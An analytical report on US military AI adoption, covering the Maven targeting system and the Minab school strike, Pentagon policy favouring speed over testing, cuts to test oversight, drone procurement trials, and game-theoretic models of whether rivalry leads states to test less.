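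Much less is public about the quality of the targets than about their number. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The models may have improved since then. These rates also measure how well software recognises objects such as trucks in images. A naval base that has stood in the same place for years doesn't need to be recognised, but planners did need to know whether the database still described each building correctly.

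Maven's most impressive result has the same gap. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using it matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites this as proof of what such software can do, and it may well be for assembling and passing on targets. But if checking one target properly, with recent images and a look at who uses the building, takes two hours, those 20 people would each need 100 hours to check 1,000 targets. Software that lets a hundredth of the staff make the list doesn't speed up the checking unless somebody improves that too.

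### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on the first day of the war. There has been no final count of the dead. Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168, and Iranian authorities told The New York Times that it was at least 175, according to Human Rights Watch.

The school building had been part of a Revolutionary Guard navy compound, but satellite images show that it had separate walls and entrances by 2017. A 2018 image shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls, and the school had its own website. Bloomberg reports that an American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Nearly seven years later, the targeting software worked in minutes, but the main database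 still listed the school as a Guard facility.

The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. The images would then date from about 2019, when the pitch and the painted walls were already there. So either the images were older than reported, or the school was visible and nobody recognised it.

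Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, although press reports say a preliminary military review in March found that American forces were probably to blame. In September a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was American and a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base next door. The US State Department rejected the mission's report.

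The mission also said that the Americans had relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The Pentagon officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed the uncorrected database entry and did not, in the published account, mention a commander. Both accounts could be true. The difference matters because planners can check a building the day before a strike, but a commander might leave within the hour.

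AI's role is far less certain. The unnamed officials said that the site was entered into Maven with its wrong label and appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. They also said that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date information. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. Bloomberg listed several causes, but NDTV went further than the officials had, reporting that the Pentagon "knows" overreliance on AI was behind the deaths. No public finding attributes the error to AI rather than to the old data or the missing human checks.

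Some of those checks were no longer in place. Bloomberg reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

It is unclear whether speed caused the error. The wrong entry had gone uncorrected through years of peacetime, so a slower campaign might also have struck the school. But officials said the order for an overwhelming first day shortened the time for finalising targets, which reduced the chance that somebody would look at a recent image. Unless the report about the commander explains the urgency, the United States, which chose the date of the attack, could have waited another day to check the fixed targets with little disadvantage.

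The Pentagon had not released its investigation by early November 2026, though officials had for months described it as nearly complete. In October, Bloomberg's sources said the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to send the final report to a committee within 30 days of completion. The bill might have little effect while the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on.

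### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output more than it deserves. It can lead people to follow a wrong suggestion, as Patriot crews did in 2003 when they accepted the computer's incorrect label for a friendly aircraft. It can also lead people to miss a problem because the computer raised no alarm. In the officials' account of Minab, staff expected Maven to warn them about stale data, and it did not.

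Language models could make this worse because they explain wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Kane and Chaudhry, who object to the Pentagon's rule that it must deploy new models within 30 days of release, worry that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates will invite too much deference. They cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to 27–85% of short factual questions. The benchmark is an imperfect guide to Maven, where a model can work from documents that users supply, and newer models may do better. It also doesn't measure automation bias, which depends on how often people notice the errors. Measuring that would require watching targeting staff work with a language model whose errors the experimenters already know.

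An experimental Air Force targeting program shows why a computer's reported confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. In 2021 the program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. A user who trusted that figure would have checked few of its results.

At a congressional human rights hearing on 16 September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that the person who presses it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Her evidence on speed came from Ukraine, where she said AI had cut decision times from hours to minutes.

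In early November, Michael told a Wall Street Journal conference that developing targets still relies less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite images and other human-led work. Of AI-generated targets, he said, "We're not that sophisticated". He declined to discuss the school, according to the Hindustan Times, which carried the Journal's report. The known facts about Minab partly support him, because human analysts had classified the site years before Maven handled it. But his account is hard to reconcile with that of Stanley, who said in May that the campaign had used Maven for strikes "across the entire battle space". Each had a reason to exaggerate, since Stanley was praising the system and Michael was defending the Pentagon's caution.

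Even if Michael is right, the critics' worry remains, because several human checks add little protection when they all depend on the same record. If five reviewers each miss a wrong label 30% of the time and check independently, all five will miss it about once in 400 cases. If they all read the same database entry and none looks at a new image, the chance stays close to 30%. Stanley wants people and machines to catch each other's mistakes, and says his office tests its algorithms diligently. But testing an algorithm would not reveal that a building had become a school. A better test would slip some entries known to be outdated into a practice target list and count how many the software and the staff each catch.

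Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some. Staff now have more reason than they did in February to assume that Maven will warn them of errors, but nobody has published how many it misses.

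## United States policy on speed and testing, 2025–2026

On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the first strikes on Iran, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on how fast he wanted the American military to adopt AI. The memorandum, published by the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, is the clearest official statement of the claim that the faster side wins. It also comes closer than Patt or Zagorodnyuk did to saying that testing should give way to speed.

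### The January memorandum

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth calls military AI a race and tells officials to manage cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables". He wants them to push out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", which means updating in less time than the opponent takes to develop countermeasures. He cites no case in which a shorter cycle decided a conflict.

He then writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a system does what its designers and users intend. Hegseth doesn't define the word, but on that reading he accepts that some systems will not do quite what people want. He applies this ranking to all military AI, although a program that suggests targets carries very different risks from one that summarises emails.

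Four of his orders bear directly on testing:

- The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) must arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. This becomes a primary criterion in buying models.
- Officials must eliminate "blockers". The list puts test and evaluation alongside data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring.
- A new Barrier Removal Board, meeting monthly, can waive any requirement that does not come from statute.
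- Seven "pace-setting projects" must each hold a first demonstration with users within six months.

Hegseth wants people to try AI systems out. One of the seven projects builds simulations, and he asks for "continuous field experimentation" with feedback in days. But he wants operators to find faults during use, and he treats much of the checking before release as an obstacle. This approach saves time only if (Net saving) holds and operators can find and report faults faster than testers would have.

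Hegseth's measures of success also favour speed. The CDAO has to track each system's deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, and the last two will largely decide which systems keep their funding. Systems would have scored well on usage and cycle time on the first day of the Iran campaign, when American missiles hit a school. The mission impact score might have reflected the mistake, depending on what the CDAO counts.

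The board cannot set aside the duty to oversee operational tests of major weapons, because Congress wrote that duty into law. The department's own rules, which appear to include its directive on autonomous weapons, lack this protection.

### The president's memorandum and Congress

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. An enduring advantage is harder to achieve than a decisive one, since the edges that Ukraine and Russia gained from new equipment mostly lasted weeks or months. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed of adoption. That is a fair description of the section on adoption, which calls for the most advanced models to be available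 "without delay".

The section on assurance supports testing more strongly than anything in Hegseth's memorandum does. It requires AI systems to be reliable and robust. It defines a reliable system as one that performs as required under given conditions, and a robust system as one that keeps performing in varied circumstances, including some its designers did not intend. A drone that flies well in mild weather may be reliable, but it also needs to be robust if soldiers will use it in a desert.

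Trump gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. He also asked for an updated directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and, if Congress funds it, an AI test range. The order to deploy models within 30 days came almost nine months before the standard test methods were due. In the meantime, agencies had their own methods but no common standard for deciding whether a new model was good enough.

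The Pentagon was already looking for ways to test faster. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* describes Mystic Depot, an effort to get companies to propose software that would run any new model through government tests and score it. Proposals were due by 24 March. If four vendors each released a model every four months, testers would receive an average of one a month, and 30-day evaluations would take up all their time. Automated tests could repeat most checks on each new model much faster. The Pentagon also wants to know whether a person working with a model does better than either alone, and investigators would want to know much the same about Maven and its users.

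Critics of NSPM-11 have concentrated on issues other than reliability in combat. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. That may be right, but a system that respects those rights could still fail in combat.

Congress has put some effort into test capacity. Section 228 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 set up a demonstration of near real-time monitoring, which could help engineers spot faults after release. A House Armed Services subcommittee has proposed text for fiscal year 2027 that would expand the demonstration, create a central register of test sites across the country, including university and commercial ones, and allow regional test hubs. If testers lose time waiting for a range, more ranges would save that time without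 reducing testing.

### Fewer people to oversee the tests

Hegseth had reorganised the testers before he wrote about speed. On 27 May 2025 he ordered DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing, to drop functions that the law does not require and to cut its civilian staff. GAO reviewed the results after a request from the Senate and published them on 30 June 2026. It lists the office's authorised civilian posts:

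| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total (sum of the rows) | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office lost two-thirds of its posts in about a month. By January it had regained a quarter of those lost posts. Cyber assessment is almost back to its old size, but land warfare has five posts, down from 19.

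The office also oversees fewer programmes, 173 in fiscal year 2025 compared with 265 the year before. Even so, the number of programmes per authorised post rose from about three before the cut to nearly six just after it, and was just under four in January 2026. This is a rough measure of workload, because a post may be vacant and one programme may need far more work than another.

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts, 106 of them filled, possibly because it counts administrative staff whom the table leaves out. It also reports that some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight, so the cuts only partly explain the shorter list.

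Hegseth said that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save $300 million a year. Even at $300,000 a post, removing 59 posts would save only about $18 million, so most of the savings would have to come from elsewhere, such as contractors. The office depends on contractors to analyze and store its test data, and a work stoppage on one support contract disrupted access to those data for about two months.

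GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left the office less able to do its job. Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they now cover more programmes, or programmes in fields they don't know well. Breaking Defense reports that one of the gaps is electronic warfare, which is important because Russian jamming has disrupted many Western weapons in Ukraine. The staff also fear that the armed services will use the "middle tier", a fast route for buying weapons, to avoid some of the tests that apply to major programmes. GAO asks Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of that route.

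The staff say that the cuts raise the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". With fewer people checking weapons, the Army might never have received the warnings about Patriot that it failed to act on before 2003. The staff are not neutral, because the cuts eliminated their colleagues' jobs. A missed fault may take years to discover.

There is little sign yet that cutting oversight has sped up delivery. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, found that the department still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget, and that some of the most expensive programmes are postponing milestones. Programmes can last decades, so one year may be too short to show an effect. But GAO recommends requiring mature technologies, which would mean learning earlier whether they work.

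### The case for moving faster

The department's case for speed is stronger than its slogans suggest. Soldiers can die because a good weapon is still being tested, but testers count only the people hurt by faulty weapons.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new jammer would save five lives a month and takes three months to test. Waiting for the test would then lead to 15 deaths that the jammer could have prevented. Suppose also that one jammer design in five has a fault that would kill 30 people before anyone found it, and that testing always catches the fault. Releasing the jammer untested would then cause six deaths on average, so a commander who insists on the full test would lose, on average, nine more people than one who skips it.

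On the same figures, with the jammer saving five lives a month, testing saves more lives than the delay loses as long as it takes less than about five weeks. A strong form of the department's argument therefore justifies cutting a three-month test to three weeks, but gives no reason to cut the three weeks. The calculation also assumes a war. In peacetime the jammer saves nobody, and delay matters only if fighting starts before it arrives. In January Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and by 28 February the United States was at war.

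The old rules also suited weapons that change slowly. A year-long test programme makes sense for a howitzer that will stay much the same for thirty years. If a model changes every month, a report that takes a year to write describes software no longer in use. Guertin, Schmidt and Robert (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, propose rebuilding testing around digital copies of weapons, AI-assisted tests and independent oversight. They want tests to keep up with the software, and do not treat them as a blocker.

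Using equipment also teaches soldiers things that testers cannot, so an army that waits for a finished product may lose to one that has practised with an unfinished version. Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة* ("Desert exercises expose weaknesses of modern American weapons"), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that Ukrainian drone operators knocked an American armoured brigade out of a mock battle in Germany earlier in 2026.

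(Bottleneck) may also become more accurate over time. The Pentagon's guidance on using AI to develop software took effect on 8 September (Harper 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). If a ten-week update takes six weeks to write, two to test and two to deliver, testing is 20% of the cycle. If AI cuts the writing to one week, the cycle falls to five weeks and testing becomes 40% of it, though it still takes two weeks. Officials will then feel more pressure to cut testing, even though the army is already getting its updates twice as fast.

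### Deadlines and new models

The seven projects had until 9 July to hold their first demonstrations. In May, Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) named only GenAI.mil, which gives the department's staff access to commercial language models, as already rolled out. Monthly progress reports go to the deputy secretary, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the other six met the deadline.

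GenAI.mil started with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August. That was almost eight months after Hegseth asked for new models within 30 days. The delay suggests that contracts, security and integration can by themselves take far longer than 30 days. It doesn't show that the 30-day target has failed, because adding a new vendor probably takes longer than updating an existing model.

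Hegseth has proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the command's planners had received more deadlines.

### Ten days at Fort Irwin

The largest public trial of the new approach was Project Convergence Capstone 6, which the Army held at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert from 20 to 29 July 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*, nearly 10,000 troops from five countries tried more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations. A regular American regiment played the enemy and could fight as it liked. The main technology tested was Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a prototype network of radios, computers, shared data and applications, some of which use AI.

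The Army knew that the heat would be a problem and wanted to see how bad it was. Temperatures reached about 43°C, though one British newspaper reported 50.5°C. Some Starlink terminals overheated and passed less data, so soldiers cooled them with wet T-shirts (Breaking Defense, *Wet tees on Starlink*, 2026). The heat forced down a drone made by Anduril, an American defence company, and other drones lost contact with their operators behind ridges. Another company's drone took ten minutes to launch after a long wait for its battery to charge. Ukrainian soldiers can launch a drone of that size in under a minute.

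Some press summaries overstated this as a general failure. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that soldiers found the live location tracking and some of the AI-backed applications useful. Officers said sharing data had cut the time needed to plan missions and brief troops by two-thirds. The most persuasive account comes from a lieutenant who was down to a single armoured vehicle on the first day. His platoon hid a drone team in a corner of the valley and, under the rules of the exercise, destroyed enemy vehicles as they drove past.

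Realistic trials are good at finding this sort of problem and use. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) describes how a team of scouts carried eleven batteries up a mountain on the first day, arrived exhausted and settled on two. Engineers would not have learned on a test bench that eleven was too many.

The trial was much worse at showing why something had gone wrong. The Army kept manufacturers out of the training area so that soldiers would have to cope alone, as in war, but many of the soldiers were still learning to use the equipment. One reported a 30-second delay and said his drone took up to ten minutes to assemble. The maker called the delay claim "suspect" and complained that its staff had had very little time to train the operators. Anduril said its drone was connected to NGC2, but none of the soldiers interviewed said that the drones they flew were.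 The exercise also did not test the drones' range, because crews had to share the airspace and mostly flew short distances. One soldier had flown a drone less than half its advertised 12 miles.

The Army Test and Evaluation Command collected technical logs along with soldiers' comments, which should help separate faults in the network from mistakes in using it. The command calls the exercise part of a "Continuous Evaluation Campaign" that has followed two divisions for nearly a year, which is close to what the Defense Science Board recommended. But on the day the exercise ended, officials declared it a success and said they would send core parts of NGC2 to more units. Two weeks later the command was still working on its results. The Army had also picked Anduril to lead the network's data layer in June, a month before the test in the heat, under a contract worth up to $20 billion.

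Buying before the results are in is less risky for software, which the Army can change later, than for radios and computers, which it would have to replace. Joseph Welch, who manages the programme, made the same distinction, saying it is more straightforward to give units the data and applications than the hardware. General Christopher LaNeve, the acting Army chief, promised to "walk away" from equipment that did not perform as advertised. The officials have not named those systems.

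Brigadier General Shane Taylor, who runs the network hardware, sees the wet T-shirts as evidence that the Army can buy cheap commercial equipment and adapt its habits instead of spending "quadruple the cost" on a rugged version. Welch thinks the commercial approach could make equipping a division at least 50% cheaper. The argument is sensible as long as the workaround is easy, but less attractive if soldiers have to carry ice to an antenna under fire. The Army can learn little from a ten-day exercise about how often that would happen.

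### The Drone Dominance competitions

The Drone Dominance Program, the Pentagon's best-known attempt to buy quickly, depends heavily on tests. It is a two-year, $1.1 billion effort to buy more than 200,000 cheap attack drones by 2027. According to Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, the program replaces multi-year purchases with six-month rounds, called Gauntlets. In each round, military operators fly competing companies' drones, and the makers of the best performers get orders. Officials hope to bring the price down from $5,000 to about $3,000 per drone.

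| Round in 2026 | Place | What it tested | Drones ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet 1, from February | Fort Benning, Georgia | Strikes on stationary targets, without jamming | About 30,000 |
| Gauntlet 2, August | Fort Carson, Colorado | Long-range and close-quarters strikes, partly at night, with separate jamming tests | About 60,000 planned |
| Gauntlet 2.5, 13 November | Camp Grayling, Michigan | Reusable bomber drones | |

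According to Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions*, the night strike in the first round was optional and did not count towards the ranking. The winner, a fibre-optic drone, scored 99.3 points. The round had no jamming, so it could not measure that drone's main advantage, its resistance to jamming, and it did not penalise radio drones that would have failed under jamming. The Pentagon still ordered 30,000 drones based on the results.

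The second round was a much better test because it showed how well companies could manufacture drones as well as how the drones performed. ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order* reports that each company had about five weeks to deliver 120 armed drones. Officials said that all 11 platforms in the long-distance event reached 15 km, whereas only 24% of drones in the first round had reached 10 km (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). These figures are not quite comparable, because one counts types of drone and the other individual drones, and a qualifying round with 49 companies had already removed weaker entrants. But the improvement is probably real, and it took about six months. GAO says leading companies also improve their products between tests.

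Operators flew enough sorties to tell good drones from bad ones, but not to rank similar ones. They flew 1,858 sorties with 23 platforms, or about 80 each. If a drone succeeds in 80% of its sorties, 80 sorties leave its true success rate uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. If the testers split those sorties evenly between day and night and between two kinds of mission, the uncertainty for each combination doubles to about 18 points.

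Rare faults are harder to find. A fault that occurs once in 100 flights has a 45% chance of never appearing in 80 sorties, but in an order of 6,000 drones it would affect about 60. If those drones only crash, the loss is a few hundred thousand dollars, which is easy to accept (Tolerable harm), but a fault that sets off a warhead beside the crew is not.

Delivery took longer than the contest. By June, the services had received a first batch and nearly 2,000 more of the 30,000 drones from the first round. At the pace of 30 to 40 days that Molloy reports from Ukraine, an opponent could adapt about five times between rounds. Production again seems to be a bigger constraint than testing.

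The Michigan round was the fastest so far. Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* reports that the American company Swarm Defense built its prototype in two and a half weeks. Six of the eight competitors were Ukrainian, which gives the Pentagon a way to buy designs from people who have already used them in combat. The day probably showed which makers can respond quickly and whose drones fly, but it could not show whether mass-produced drones would match the prototypes or how well they would work after months in storage.

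The Pentagon could test whether its drones work against the latest jamming by flying 30 from a delivered batch. At $5,000 per drone, the test would cost about $150,000, or 0.1% of the price of 30,000 drones.

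## Whether rivalry pushes both sides to test less

If American officials cut testing because they fear China, and Chinese officials cut it because they fear the United States, both countries could end up with less reliable weapons and no lead over each other. People who worry about this usually reason from three premises:

1. (Head start) Each side gains by fielding a new system before its rival does.
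2. (Delay) Testing takes time, so a side that tests less can field sooner.
3. (Secrecy) Neither side can see how much the other tests.

They conclude that both sides will test less than both would choose if they could agree on an amount and hold each other to it.

The argument does not need (Secrecy). If the other two premises hold, a side that can watch its rival's tests still gains by cutting its own. But secrecy lets officials assume the worst about the other side, and it stops anyone from checking whether a promise to test is kept. (Delay) is close to (Bottleneck) and has the same weakness, since production caused more delay than testing did in Ukraine and in the Pentagon's drone purchases.

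Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, makes part of the argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argues that military superiority is not the same as security, because a strong military can deter attacks but not accidents. New technologies also spread quickly to countries that may spend less on safety, and a pathogen or computer virus that escapes from one country can harm another. His main claim is that accidents will multiply as complex systems spread, which could happen even if nobody reduced testing.

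Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for military competition in AI, as he explains in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7% of its budget, while one standard definition of an arms race requires military spending to grow by more than 10% a year. But he warns that if governments believe they are in a race, they may field AI systems before fully testing them. He also sees a pressure against this, since armed forces want equipment that works and often build it to survive rougher conditions than commercial products do.

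His clearest case of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Short of time, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors. In April 2000 that airflow caused a crash that killed 19 people. But no rival set the schedule, and the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight and still took 25 years from conception to first deployment. So armed forces sometimes cut tests without a rival to race against, and cutting them does not necessarily make armed forces fast.

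### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model the race argument mathematically. Their model describes teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but they say it can apply to other races in which arriving first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's project succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins every team. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

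Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety level *s*. To overtake, the other team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*. The two are equal when

*s* = *d* / *e*.

The leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1, because the other team would overtake it if it chose more. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 1, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

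This leaves both teams worse off. At enmity 0.5, the leader would still have won if both had chosen total safety. Its expected payoff would have been 1 instead of 0.4, and its rival's 0.5 instead of 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information can make the race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to two teams that each draw a capability at random between 0 and µ. When µ is larger, capability matters more and a team gains less by cutting safety.

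| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, µ = 2, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, µ = 1, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing has little reason to cut safety, because it can't tell whether doing so would win the race, as it could if it saw a rival close behind. But the chance of disaster can be high even when nobody knows anything, and is 60% with five teams, µ = 2 and enmity 1.

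### When luck matters

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, using a number called decisiveness for how reliably a lead turns into a win. By its formula, a team with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20.

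More decisive races are usually more dangerous. In the main example, enmity is 0.9, and when decisiveness is above about 6, letting both states see each other's capability is riskier than letting each see only its own. Below that level it is safer, because states can see that cutting corners would gain them little.

The claim that the faster side wins is therefore part of the danger. A government has a strong reason to cut tests if it believes small leads settle wars, and much less reason if it thinks leads usually last only until the opponent adapts, as they have in Ukraine. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly warn that hype about rapid progress may raise risk unnecessarily. They also expect little corner-cutting on a new fighter jet or tank, because the side that comes second loses little.

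Their historical cases are less convincing about testing. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Soviet secrecy and boasting had clearly sped up the American programme, but their account is about how many missiles each side had, not whether tests were skipped.

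### Who a faulty weapon harms

The model fits war badly in one important respect. It assumes that a failure ruins everyone, but a shell that misses or a battery that shoots down a friendly aircraft mostly harms the army that fielded it and benefits the opponent.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that when each competitor alone suffers the harm from its own mistakes, greater potential harm gives it more reason to wait. A shared catastrophe does not have this effect, because it would also strike a competitor that held back.

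Suppose one rule in the model changes, so that if the first system fails, the rival wins because it has time to finish its own tests. At enmity 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader now chooses a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.2. The rival could overtake by cutting its safety to 0.4, which would give it a 40% chance of winning, but it has the same chance if it waits for the leader's system to fail. Rivalry still reduces safety, since a team without a rival would choose 1, but the rule change lowers the chance of failure from 80% to 40%.

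The incentive to test is weaker when other people bear the harm:

- **Civilians.** An army that hits a school by mistake may lose support at home and abroad, but it doesn't lose a battery or a crew. Russia kept developing its V2U drone despite civilian casualties.
- **Escalation.** A false alarm or a collision could start a war that neither side wants, which is close to the shared disaster in the model. *Machine Failing* calls an accident at sea one of the most likely triggers of a conflict between the United States and China, and recalls the computerised early-warning systems that produced nuclear near-misses during the Cold War. The Decoder describes a newer danger, in which one military floods social media with false signals to deceive its opponent's AI and sets off an escalation it did not intend.

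The argument that rivalry pushes both sides to test less is weakest for small attack drones, because their users notice the failures and suffer the consequences. It is strongest for early-warning and command systems, where a rare fault could harm both countries and there is little chance of finding it in combat beforehand.

### What states have done since 2025

No record from 2025 or 2026 has come to light that shows a state dropping a planned test because of a rival's progress. Such a record would be the best evidence for the race argument. The American memorandum of January 2026 comes closest, since it calls military AI a race and lists testing among the "blockers". Yet Hegseth had justified the earlier cuts to the Pentagon's test office as removing redundant work and saving money. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that arms-race talk about China helps to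 weaken limits on AI risk, and that AI companies resist pre-release checks as too burdensome. If so, rivalry may be partly an excuse for cuts that some people wanted anyway.

Rivalry seems to speed up buying. According to BusinessWorld, American officials presented a plan to field thousands of autonomous drones by the end of 2025 as an answer to China's larger numbers. But an army can buy more drones without testing each design less.

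Wars between smaller powers may also affect how much other countries test. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that such wars prove AI in combat instead of on test ranges, which leaves every rival less time to plan. Officials elsewhere might then conclude that a combat-proven drone needs no further trials, which would be a mistake if they meant to use it in very different conditions, such as over the open sea.

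### What is known about China

China is trying to move fast. In a 2022 speech, Xi Jinping called on the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to build "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" (Euronews, 2026). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for AI in areas such as command, intelligence and targeting. These documents show what the PLA wants to buy but are a poor guide to what it has fielded. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI, because there is no reliable information.

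Chinese experts and policymakers seem concerned about AI testing, though many Americans assume that China will test less to catch up. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, told Lawfare that he spent about six months reading Chinese journal articles on AI and warfare to check such beliefs. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reports that Chinese experts worry about the PLA's weak standards and its testing and evaluation practices, and that many of them want military AI to be trustworthy. In 2023, an American analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* found Chinese policymakers wary of using generative AI without careful testing.

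These findings only partly support the American assumption. Chinese testing may well be poor, but Chinese experts writing in journals see this as a problem to fix rather than an acceptable result of moving fast, though they may have little say over what the PLA does. The findings also do not show that rivalry caused the poor testing. The PLA has little combat experience and lacks much of the data it needs to train military AI, so it might test badly even without an American rival.

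A more recent sign is a Chinese article from May 2026 that urged commanders to learn to use new equipment and train for harder conditions. The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China’s rapid weapon development?* (2026) calls it a rare warning from a military that usually shows off its weapons, at a time when China has sped up production and fielding. Training is different from testing, but if units are struggling with new weapons, the PLA probably knows less than it should about how those weapons perform when ordinary troops use them.

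China has said little publicly about testing. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesperson said that all relevant weapons must stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reported American demands that technology companies allow unrestricted military use of their AI, so he had a reason to sound responsible.

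### Proposals for restraint

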